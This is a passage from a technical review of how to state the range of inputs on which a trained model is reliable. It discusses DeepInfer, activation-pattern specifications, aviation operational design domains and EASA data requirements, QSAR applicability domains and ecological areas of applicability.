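Models trained on the same table have the same conformance constraints, even if they fail on different inputs. DeepInfer, a tool by Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, instead derives conditions from the trained network (*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, 2024).

The idea comes from Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. Given a program and a requirement on its output, the weakest precondition describes exactly the inputs for which the output meets that requirement. If a program computes y = 2x + 3 and the requirement is y ≥ 11, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 4.

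DeepInfer starts by requiring a network's final output to be at least 0.95. If the last step is a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, its input must be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The tool turns this into a condition on the values that the last layer receives, which the previous layer's output must then meet. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input columns and has a limit for each one.

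Converting a condition on a layer's output into limits on its inputs can be exact when there is a single input and a single output. But a layer adds many inputs together, and limits on the separate inputs usually can't express a condition on their sum. DeepInfer uses a least-squares inverse, which picks one solution out of many. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − x₂ and the result must be at least 10. The smallest solution of x₁ − x₂ = 10 is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −5. Using these values as the limits x₁ ≥ 5 and x₂ ≥ −5 accepts (5, 0), for which the difference is only 5, and rejects (20, −10), for which it is 30.

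The published formula also wrongly subtracts a layer's constant after the inversion instead of before. For y = 2x + 3 and y ≥ 11, it gives x ≥ 2.5 instead of x ≥ 4. Even an exact weakest precondition would guarantee only that the output reaches 0.95, and Hein and colleagues found networks that were more confident than that on noise.

DeepInfer doesn't treat its limits as strict conditions either. It counts how often each column breaks its limit in a validation set and uses the average count as a threshold. It then compares a new input's violations with this threshold and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. In a contract of Meyer's kind, a call that breaks even one condition is invalid. DeepInfer's output is therefore a heuristic estimate of trustworthiness and has to be judged by its results.

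Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 small networks on four tables of between 8 and 28 columns, about diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and credit applicants. They measured recall, the share of correct predictions that a tool accepts. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 for their tool and 0.59 for SelfChecker, an earlier tool that compares a network's internal features with those of its training examples. A tool that accepts every prediction has a recall of 1, so recall means little without the share of wrong predictions that the tool also accepts.

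DeepInfer accepted a very high share of predictions, including wrong ones. For a diabetes network with an accuracy of 78%, it accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions and 33 of 34 wrong ones. For one of the house-price networks, it accepted 99% of the correct predictions and 88% of the wrong ones. SelfChecker separated them far better on that network, accepting 90% and 36%. Its low average comes largely from networks it wasn't designed for. It had been evaluated on image networks with more than eight layers, and it crashed on five of the 29 small networks.

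The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions. But the test sets ranged from 153 to 2,116 rows, and a larger set will usually have more of both. The results for another diabetes network conflict, since one table lists 116 of 153 predictions as rejected and another lists all 153 as accepted. These experiments give little reason to rely on DeepInfer as a membership test, let alone as a precondition.

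Ahmed and colleagues suggest extending the method to images and text by first extracting features and then inferring conditions on them. The conditions would apply to the network's internal values, so a caller would have to run part of the network to check them.

### Preconditions from units that are on or off

For some networks, true preconditions can be derived from the network's arithmetic. In a ReLU network, each on-off pattern of the units holds on one convex piece of the input space, a fact that the proof by Hein and colleagues relied on. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) used these patterns as preconditions.

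Their small example has two inputs. In its first layer, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₁ + x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. If the first unit is on and the second is off, then x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Working through the remaining layer shows that class 1 then always gets the higher score, so the two inequalities are a precondition for the answer "class 1". They cover infinitely many inputs, including (1, −1), and the proof doesn't depend on any data.

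In a larger network, fixing the state of every unit may describe a region that contains one image and a few near-copies of it. Gopinath and colleagues get larger regions, each made up of many convex pieces, by fixing only some units in a single later layer. They use a decision tree to learn suitable patterns of unit states from examples. A solver can then prove that every input with a given pattern gets the same specified answer. If the proof takes too long, developers can instead check the pattern on held-out examples, which gives only statistical evidence. The team applied the method to MNIST and to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Prophecy* (2025) develops the approach into a tool.

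Most work on verifying image networks uses a different specification, which requires the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a labelled example. Distance here means the largest change to any single pixel. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that this specifies almost nothing about new images. In their example, changing the pixels of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, made a network read it as an 8. The allowed distance around that image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, but an ordinary test image of a 1 was much farther away, even though it had no closer training image. The regions around all the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images.

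Geng and colleagues therefore look for activation patterns that images of the same digit share. The pattern for a digit includes each unit that is on for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images, or off for at least that fraction. Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer images match it. Their results for all ten digits add up to the following totals for the 10,000 test images.

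| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Matching a pattern guarantees an input's label only once a solver has proved that no input with that pattern can get a different one. Patterns with such a proof covered up to 84% of the test images, compared with 0% before. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) tries to enlarge these regions by removing from each pattern every unit that isn't needed for the proof.

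The proof establishes which answer the network gives, but that answer can be wrong. One test image that matched the verified pattern for 1 was labelled 7. Geng and colleagues use this image to show that labelled data can be imperfect, but the proof would hold whichever label was right. A handwritten l might also match the pattern, and the network would then provably classify it as a 1. An activation pattern can guarantee that the network treats a large set of inputs consistently, but someone still has to decide whether those inputs belong in the intended region.

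Activation patterns have worked directly on images, unlike conformance constraints and DeepInfer. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with balls on CIFAR-10 photographs, and could then verify balls with up to ten times the usual radius. Neither they nor Gopinath and colleagues tested text. The patterns are lists of internal units, so a program can check them quickly, but a reader can't learn anything about pens or paper from them.

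### A domain built from operating records

For many safety-critical systems, experts write down the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should work. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead construct this domain from recorded operating conditions, such as the altitudes and speeds at which aircraft flew.

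Each distinct recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor with an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, like a bell curve. The affinities combine into

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two anchors have affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 at some point, and all others are negligible, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Several moderately close anchors can therefore support a point that none of them would support alone. The result resembles balls around the examples, but with soft edges. The method sets the width of the bell curves from the typical distance between neighbouring anchors, and makes the curves narrower around isolated anchors.

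A point belongs to the domain if its total affinity reaches a threshold, which split conformal calibration sets to limit false exclusions. Developers can also supply points they know are outside the domain. If the affinity at such a point is too high, the program repeatedly narrows the bell curve that contributes most to it. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, but it guarantees exclusion only at the points supplied, so an unlisted unsafe condition may remain inside the domain.

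They also prove that the volume on which the constructed and true domains disagree shrinks to zero as records accumulate. The theorem assumes that the records are independent and spread evenly over the true domain, and it covers a fixed threshold with no correction for outside points. Real flight records are hardly spread evenly. The proof also bounds how far the constructed domain can extend past the true edge. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound shrinks like N^(−1/n) for N anchors and n variables, so halving it takes about 16 times as many records for four variables and 128 times as many for seven.

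The aviation test used simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known. The vertical version had 622,110 anchors and four variables: relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advice to the pilot. The horizontal version had 385,925 anchors and seven variables. Christensen and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for at most 10% false exclusions and tested a million new points on each version.

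| Version | Share of accepted points inside the true domain | Share of points inside the true domain that the method accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | over 99% | 59% |
| Horizontal | over 99% | 46% |

The method almost never accepted a point from outside, whereas accepting everything would have given 79% and 74% in the middle column. But it rejected about half of the legitimate points, far more than the calibrated 10%. The two figures are consistent because the calibration applies only to new points from the same source as the records. Half the test points were instead drawn uniformly from slightly enlarged ranges, and the records contained no points from large parts of the true domain. A four-row table can describe that domain completely, since it was a range or a list of permitted values for each variable, but the 622,110 anchors describe only part of it.

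The method does better when the domain has a hole in it. In another test, the researchers removed all states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records accepted 54.7% of new points from the removed region. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when the researchers supplied records from that region as examples of points outside the domain.

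The method's results depend heavily on the threshold as variables are added. In an artificial five-variable example with 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain, because many small affinities added up. Calibrated thresholds accepted between 0.2% and 6% of outside points across three artificial domains, including one with five variables.

Numerical encoding is also a problem, because the affinity treats bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart when they are almost the same direction. More seriously, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the domain reflects where records are dense, not where the system is safe. It therefore includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes safe ones that were not.

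The method's artificial tests go up to twelve variables, and none of its tests uses images or text. On raw images, it would have the same weakness as pixel distances. The convergence theorem might also not apply, because it requires a domain with positive volume, and images that form only a thin sheet in pixel space have none. A developer could still use the method for a camera system by recording the conditions around each picture, such as altitude, distance and time of day, but someone would first have to choose which conditions to record.

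## Can the range be stated in named conditions?

Suitable conditions are properties of a situation that people can name and measure without inspecting the model, such as the weather, the distance to an object or the camera angle. For the bank's digit recogniser, an operational design domain might list the permitted pen widths, ink colours, papers and scanners. A clerk can check these four conditions at the counter, but nobody could check the 784 grey values of an image there.

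The short description leaves most of the image unspecified. Ten conditions with ten possible values each have 10¹⁰ combinations, so the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grids average about 10¹⁸⁷⁸ per combination. Nearly all of those grids are random noise, but real photographs with the same description differ too. Two photographs of a runway in clear weather from the same distance and angle may show different shadows, tyre marks and fields, and a network may have learned to rely on any of these.

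Developers can use named conditions to estimate a component's error rate in a new place. If P(c) is the share of inputs with a combination of conditions c, and R(c) is the error rate on those inputs, the overall error rate is Σ P(c)R(c). For example, a runway detector that misses 1% of runways in clear weather and 5% in fog would miss 1.4% at an airport with fog on 10% of approaches, and 3% at one with fog on half of them. The 3% figure depends on the detector also missing 5% of runways in the new airport's fog, so developers still need the same-distribution assumption, but only for inputs with the same description.

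### Categories of data in an aircraft's domain

Aircraft makers wrote down operating conditions long before they used machine learning. A flight envelope, for instance, gives the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work properly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, extend this practice to learned components. They start from the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and pass part of them down to each subsystem and then to the model. The conditions describe the environment (air temperature, snow, the brightness of a camera image), the aircraft's own state (altitude, pitch) and its health, such as whether the component must still work after a sensor fails.

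Their example is a model for use during take-off. The component containing the model must cover speeds from zero to 0.4 times the speed of sound (Mach 0.4) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to 0 feet and above. The data shape the written domain here only because somebody noticed the shortage and decided how to handle it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the component isn't meant for them or the specification is wrong, and nobody can tell which from the take-off records.

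Kaakai and colleagues sort the inputs that a model may meet in operation into categories.

| Category | Position relative to the model's domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one condition at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | On the boundary, with several conditions at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
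| Infeasible corner case | Outside, though each value is permitted separately | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of an error | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside according to the listed conditions, but unsuitable because of an unlisted one | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

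An inlier looks like ordinary data, but comparison with an independent sensor can expose it. Novelty data are harder to deal with because a runtime monitor may be unable to catch them. In the example, the developers listed altitude and Mach number but not air temperature, and in warm air the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. As Kaakai and colleagues point out, developers who knew how to recognise such inputs would have added the relevant condition to the list. They recommend searching thoroughly for missing conditions during development and adding any that tests or experience in service reveal.

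Novelty is also the category that matters most for images. The take-off model lacked one condition, but photographs with the same description can differ in thousands of ways, and any of these could be the missing condition.

### The European requirements on data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same categories in its guidance on machine learning. In Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024), EASA asks applicants to define the parameters of the component's domain, have experts review them, and show that the data are complete and representative. Developers can assess completeness by dividing the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. Data are representative if they were sampled independently and in the right proportions.

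Completeness thus concerns which conditions the data cover, and representativeness concerns how often each one occurs. A data set of limited size may be unable to satisfy both. If an aircraft meets icing on one flight in 1,000, a representative set of 10,000 flights has about ten with icing, too few to cover every combination of altitude and speed. A set with the same number of flights for every combination of icing, altitude and speed would contain far too much icing to be representative.

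EASA requires test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" but sets no fixed threshold for that level. Developers have to justify it case by case, with a good deal of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that applicants get only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for its learned component.

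When applicants evaluate the trained model's performance, EASA asks them to cover all pairs of parameters. For ten parameters with ten intervals each, that means 4,500 combinations (100 for each of 45 pairs) instead of ten billion. But tests that cover every pair can miss a danger that depends on three parameters at once. Suppose an aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute towards another that flies level 1,000 feet above it, with 30 seconds to their closest approach. They will then be at the same altitude. Tests could include the same climb and gap with only 10 seconds left, the same gap and time without a climb, and the same climb and time with a gap of 200 feet. These tests would include every pair of values from the dangerous case, but in each one the aircraft would pass at least 600 feet apart.

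These requirements are still changing. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a first proposal for detailed rules, published on 10 November 2025, and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. The new issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers operations with no person present. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March, and EASA had not answered them as of September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would adapt the rules to particular fields of aviation. Engineers have been working from Issue 02, which is guidance rather than law.

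### Cell coverage in a collision-avoidance system

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to express the requested completeness as a number. They studied VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Christensen and colleagues had derived a domain for a similar system automatically from records, but here the engineers chose the ranges themselves. They divided each variable into intervals, and each combination of intervals forms a cell.

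| Variable | Range | Intervals | Intervals after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

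Multiplying the numbers of intervals gives 55,296,000 cells. The team reduced this to 192,000 by merging all values of the previous advice, which doesn't describe the aircraft's positions, and all vertical speeds of the other aircraft, which flew level in their scenarios.

They then removed cells they considered harmless. Two aircraft are in danger if they can come within 100 feet of each other vertically by the time of closest approach, τ. With a maximum climb or descent of 3,200 feet per minute, this is possible only if the altitude gap is at most 100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × τ. At τ = 10 seconds, the limit is about 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds it covers the full range of 1,500 feet. The team also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, these rules removed 60.2% of the cells, leaving 76,416.

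Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations. These filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, so a filled cell held about 300 records on average. The reduction removed more than two thirds of the filled cells, which lowered coverage to 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising, since the earlier simulations weren't designed to cover the domain, but it shows that the number of records is a poor guide to coverage.

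The reduction cuts the number of empty cells left to fill from 185,545 to 74,415. The program also lists the empty cells, so engineers can simulate an encounter for each one. This is an advantage of named conditions, because nobody could request examples from an empty region of pixel space.

The team says the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this is true only under the team's assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, a gap of 1,500 feet can become dangerous in about 13 seconds instead of 26. The system uses its previous advice to avoid switching back and forth, so its output may differ between states that now share a cell. Aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the system doesn't advise the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. Whether those cells are harmless therefore depends partly on the component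 under test.

Even full coverage wouldn't establish that the system works. A cell counts as filled once a single record falls into it, whatever the system advised. Each cell also contains many states, since it spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and the correct advice may change from "climb" to "descend" within it. Stefani and colleagues compare this with a model from software testing, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty part, disturbs the program's internal state and changes the output. Filling a cell meets only the first condition. A separate statistical question is how many correct answers a cell needs before it supports an error rate.

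### Measuring representativeness

A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), compares the recorded distribution of each parameter with a target. Developers take the target from real operations if they can, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement.

EASA mentions the chi-squared test for such comparisons, but the team found it unsuitable for large data sets. For a fixed mismatch, the test's result grows in proportion to the number of records. Suppose a parameter has two values that should be equally common, but one makes up 50.1% of the records. With 2,000 records, the result is 0.008, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million records, it is 7.9, so the data fail the test even though the difference hardly matters.

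The team prefers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the target share of an interval and Q(x) its share in the data. D is 0 when the two distributions match and doesn't grow just because there are more records. As engineering guidance, Stefani and colleagues suggest calling values below 0.05 excellent, values from 0.05 up to 0.15 good, and values of 0.5 or more a failure.

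A data set can get a good score and still lack a condition. Suppose icing should make up 1% of the records but never occurs in them, while everything else is in proportion. The method replaces the empty interval's share with one in a million to keep D finite. D is then about 0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or 0.08, which counts as good. Only the completeness check, the next step in the procedure, would find the missing icing. The comparison also treats each parameter separately, so it can't detect that snow and darkness never occur together if each occurs in the right proportion.

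### Components that use a camera

The collision-avoidance system's five named conditions are also its only inputs. A camera-based component receives pixels, so a list of named conditions describes the scene but leaves the pixel values largely undetermined. EASA acknowledges that named parameters may be too shallow for images, since "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds".

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of mostly synthetic images for training runway detectors. It defines the domain by the aircraft's position within a cone in front of the runway and by its pitch, roll and yaw. Developers can cover any part of this domain by generating a view from the required position. But positions and angles don't describe worn markings, a wet surface or a road beside the airport that resembles a runway.

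Requirements for pedestrian detection have a similar gap. *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) requires the detector in SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system, to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. It also requires the data to include a sufficient range of pedestrians and surroundings. A tester can measure the detection rate, but someone has to decide which differences between pedestrians the range must cover.

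Age is one of the conditions to name. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled people by age, gender and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. A range defined only by weather, distance and camera angle would hide this difference, and a thousand photographs taken under one combination of those conditions might not include a single child.

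For images, EASA also describes a program that estimates the probability that a whole data set comes from the right distribution. The program should give high values to data sets from that distribution and low values to others. Developers can check this without labeling any images, but they need examples of unsuitable data sets. The reliability of the check therefore depends on which examples they choose, as it did for the detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

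### Rebuilding a data set from its recipe

Researchers can test how much a dataset's description captures by following it to collect the data again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet's makers had searched the web for pictures of each class and asked paid workers which ones contained it. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with other photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and chose ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

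Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test images than on the old ones, even though both sets fitted the same description. The classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers selected images. They recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed the named object. For the main version of the new test set, they matched these frequencies to those of the original. When they instead used the images with the highest frequencies, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. Both versions fit the description "Flickr photographs of these 1,000 classes, checked by workers".

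*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop to a bias in the matching. The replication estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The new photographs also came from a pool with more doubtful images than the original test set had.

An invented example shows how these two facts combine. Suppose workers select clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that 7 out of 10 workers select a particular image. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is clear is 66% if 80% of the images in its pool are clear, but 25% if only 40% are. Images with this score have an average true selection frequency of 76% in the better pool and 60% in the poorer one, so matching the scores selects harder images from the poorer pool.

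After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. If they are right, most of the drop came from a condition that the researchers had named but measured too roughly. This supports the use of named conditions, but it also means that they must be measured more precisely. Ten judgements per image weren't enough for this one, and a classifier in use normally receives images that nobody has judged.

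### Identifying the source of an image

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, looked for differences that a general description leaves out. They trained a network to tell which of three large, varied collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. It classified 84.7% of new images correctly, compared with about 45% for human volunteers and 33% for guessing. As a control, they trained networks to tell apart three sets drawn at random from a single collection. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so the original network hadn't merely memorised its examples.

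The accuracy of 84.7% also implies that the total variation distance from any one collection to the other two averages at least 77%. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues would therefore allow a system trained on one collection to abstain on more than three quarters of the images from another. "Varied pictures from the web" would be a poor statement of the range for such a system.

Zeng, Yin and Liu investigated what the network could be using in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024). They removed most of the information from each image and trained networks on what was left. The networks still did better than chance when given only object outlines, a written caption or even the average colour. The pictures' subjects explain part of this, since YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many objects on plain backgrounds.

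A developer could add some of these differences, such as whether a picture shows people, to the list of conditions. Others may not matter. A network can identify a collection by its average colour, but a classifier that ignores colour could work equally well on all three collections. These experiments show that descriptions omit systematic differences, but not which omissions cause errors.

### Limits based on human tolerance

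In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Marsso and colleagues propose that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the component's decision either. Limits for image quality could then be set without deriving them from the training data. A limit on blur, for example, would depend on how much blur people can tolerate.

To find such limits, the researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, and had about 2,000 people identify what the photographs showed. They measured the size of each alteration by how much visual information it removed, and used the answers to estimate how large an alteration could be before people's performance fell. Up to that point, a developer can require a component to stay as accurate as it was on the unaltered images, or to keep giving the same answers. The developer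 can test the second requirement without knowing the right answers. The team applied the requirements to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing tests had missed.

This approach defines part of the intended region, and testing then shows whether the component is reliable there. It would have exposed the failure that Hosseini and colleagues found on negative images, because their human volunteers handled negatives almost as well as ordinary images.

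People's tolerance isn't always the right standard. A landing system may have to work in fog too thick for a pilot to see through, and people's ability to recognise pictures can't set limits for a component that reads altitudes and speeds. The method also starts from photographs the developers already have. If those photographs show only adults, blurring and darkening them won't reveal whether the detector recognises a child.

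## How do chemistry, ecology and materials science state the range of a fitted model?

In several sciences, a model's inputs are quantities that people can name. Chemists predict a molecule's toxicity from its weight and structure, ecologists predict which species live in a place from its climate, and materials scientists predict the force on an atom from the positions of its neighbours. All three fields have methods for stating where such a model applies, and researchers have measured how well distance from the training data predicts the model's error.

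### The applicability domain in chemistry

A quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, is a model fitted to chemicals that laboratories have tested. It predicts a property of an untested chemical from descriptors, which are numbers computed from the molecule's structure. Since 2007, European law has let companies use such predictions where test results are lacking, if they can justify the model.

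The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), which its member countries agreed on, list "a defined domain of applicability" among the things that should accompany a QSAR. Every QSAR needs one because it is reliable only for certain kinds of structures, properties and mechanisms.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators how to use this domain. It doesn't prescribe a method for defining one, but the definition must be detailed enough for an assessor to judge whether a given substance is inside the domain, outside it or near its boundary. If the substance is clearly outside, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction, but may make an exception when the substance can't be tested and the regulator still needs a number. Near the boundary, the assessor relies on other evidence,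 such as the model's performance on similar substances. Even inside the domain, the assessor must check separately whether the prediction is reliable, so the domain guarantees less than a software contract does.

Developers should also measure the model's performance within the domain they define. A narrower domain generally improves measured performance, so a low error rate means little unless the developer also states the domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, or about 37%.

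### A leverage example with two variables

Some developers use a box of ranges or a convex hull, with the weaknesses already described. Another common choice is leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, taking into account how the descriptors vary together. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* gives the usual formula,

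h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the new chemical's descriptors and X has one row for each training chemical. The customary limit is 3(p + 1)/n, for p descriptors and n training chemicals. If x and every row of X also contain a 1 for the model's constant term, the average leverage of the training chemicals is (p + 1)/n, so the limit is three times the average.

Suppose a model has 90 training chemicals and two descriptors, molecular weight and water repellency. Both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so heavier molecules tend to repel water more. The formula then becomes

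h = [1 + (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36]/90,

and the limit is 3 × 3/90, or 0.10. A molecule at (2, 2) is unusually heavy and unusually water-repellent. Its leverage is 0.06, so it is inside the domain. A molecule at (1, −1) is closer to the average in both descriptors, but its leverage is 0.12, so it is outside. Few training chemicals are heavier than average and also less water-repellent than average.

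In linear regression, leverage multiplied by the variance of the measurement noise gives the variance of the prediction that results from noise in the training data. At a leverage of 0.12, the standard error of the prediction is about 35% of the noise in a single measurement. But this calculation assumes that the true relationship is linear. A leverage limit also always encloses a single ellipse around the centre of the training data, so if the training chemicals formed a ring, the empty middle would have the lowest leverage.

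### Different domains for the same chemicals

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) applied several definitions of a model's range to the same model. The model predicts how strongly a chemical accumulates in living things from five descriptors, and was trained on 378 chemicals. It was tested on 95 held-out chemicals from its own collection and 108 from another. Its typical error on its own collection was 0.60 on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a factor of ten, so 0.60 is a factor of four.

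In the table, "extra error" is the typical error on excluded chemicals minus the typical error on accepted ones.

| Definition of the domain | Excluded from the other collection (of 108) | Extra error | Excluded from the model's own collection (of 95) | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each descriptor | 2 | 1.80 | 0 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5 | 0.16 | 6 | −0.17 |
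| Average distance to the five nearest training chemicals | 11 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.03 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.37 | 22 | −0.05 |
| Density | 46 | 0.37 | 29 | 0.16 |

The density method excluded 46 of the 108 chemicals, and the range check excluded two. Those two had very large errors, but the range check let through most of the other bad predictions. Among the model's own 95 chemicals, distance was nearly useless, and two methods excluded chemicals that the model predicted slightly better than the rest. Those 95 came from a random split of one collection, so few were really unfamiliar.

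The choice of threshold also mattered. With the Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to leverage, five ways of setting the threshold excluded between 0 and 27 of the 108 chemicals. The disagreement was smaller in *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding*, where four definitions excluded between one and three of 42 test compounds.

Some developers combine several definitions of the domain, but in opposite ways. *GenoITS*, a set of tools for predicting damage to DNA, runs four tests and counts a compound as inside the domain if it passes any one of them. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, a study of models that predict smells, requires a molecule to pass both of its tests. A developer who states only that a chemical is "inside the applicability domain" therefore leaves out much of what a user needs to know.

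### The area of applicability in ecology

Ecologists often fit a model to places where somebody has taken samples, then use it to fill in the rest of a map. A 2019 world map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil, gave values for central Africa and north-east Asia, although none of its samples came from there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, used this map to illustrate the need for an "area of applicability", the area in which a model's published error holds on average. (This is the ecologist Hanna Meyer, not the Meyer of the courier contract.)

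Their dissimilarity index is the distance from a new place to the nearest training site, divided by the average distance between training sites. Before measuring these distances, the method rescales each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies it by its importance. In their tests, importance was the increase in the model's error when they shuffled that variable's values.

Suppose temperature has a weight of 10 and rainfall a weight of 1. A place that differs from its nearest training site by half a standard deviation in temperature and two in rainfall is at a distance of √(5² + 2²), or 5.4. If the two differences are swapped, the distance is 20. Leverage would treat both variables alike, even if the model hardly used rainfall.

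The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which developers divide the training sites into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute an index for each training site in the same way, using the nearest site from a different group, and set the threshold so that 95% of these values fall below it. Cross-validation measures the error of predictions made at these distances, so that error should also apply to new places at similar distances.

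They chose the figure of 95% after 972 simulations based on Europe's climate, in which they knew the true value everywhere. In one simulation, with 50 training sites and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The correlation between the dissimilarity index and the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Disagreement among the trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors on the map.

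Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that these conditions are favourable. The simulated values depended only on climate, so most errors came from climates missing from the training data. If climate explained only part of what lives in a place, errors would also occur close to the training sites, and the index would predict errors less well.

### Clustered samples

Field workers often take many samples in a few accessible places. Meyer and Pebesma imitated this by placing ten training sites around each of 50 locations. When cross-validation splits these sites into random groups, a site's nearest neighbour in another group is usually close by, which makes prediction easy. Meyer and Pebesma then repeated the cross-validation with whole clusters held out.

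| Cross-validation | Estimated error | Area of applicability | True error in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.021 | small | 0.024 |
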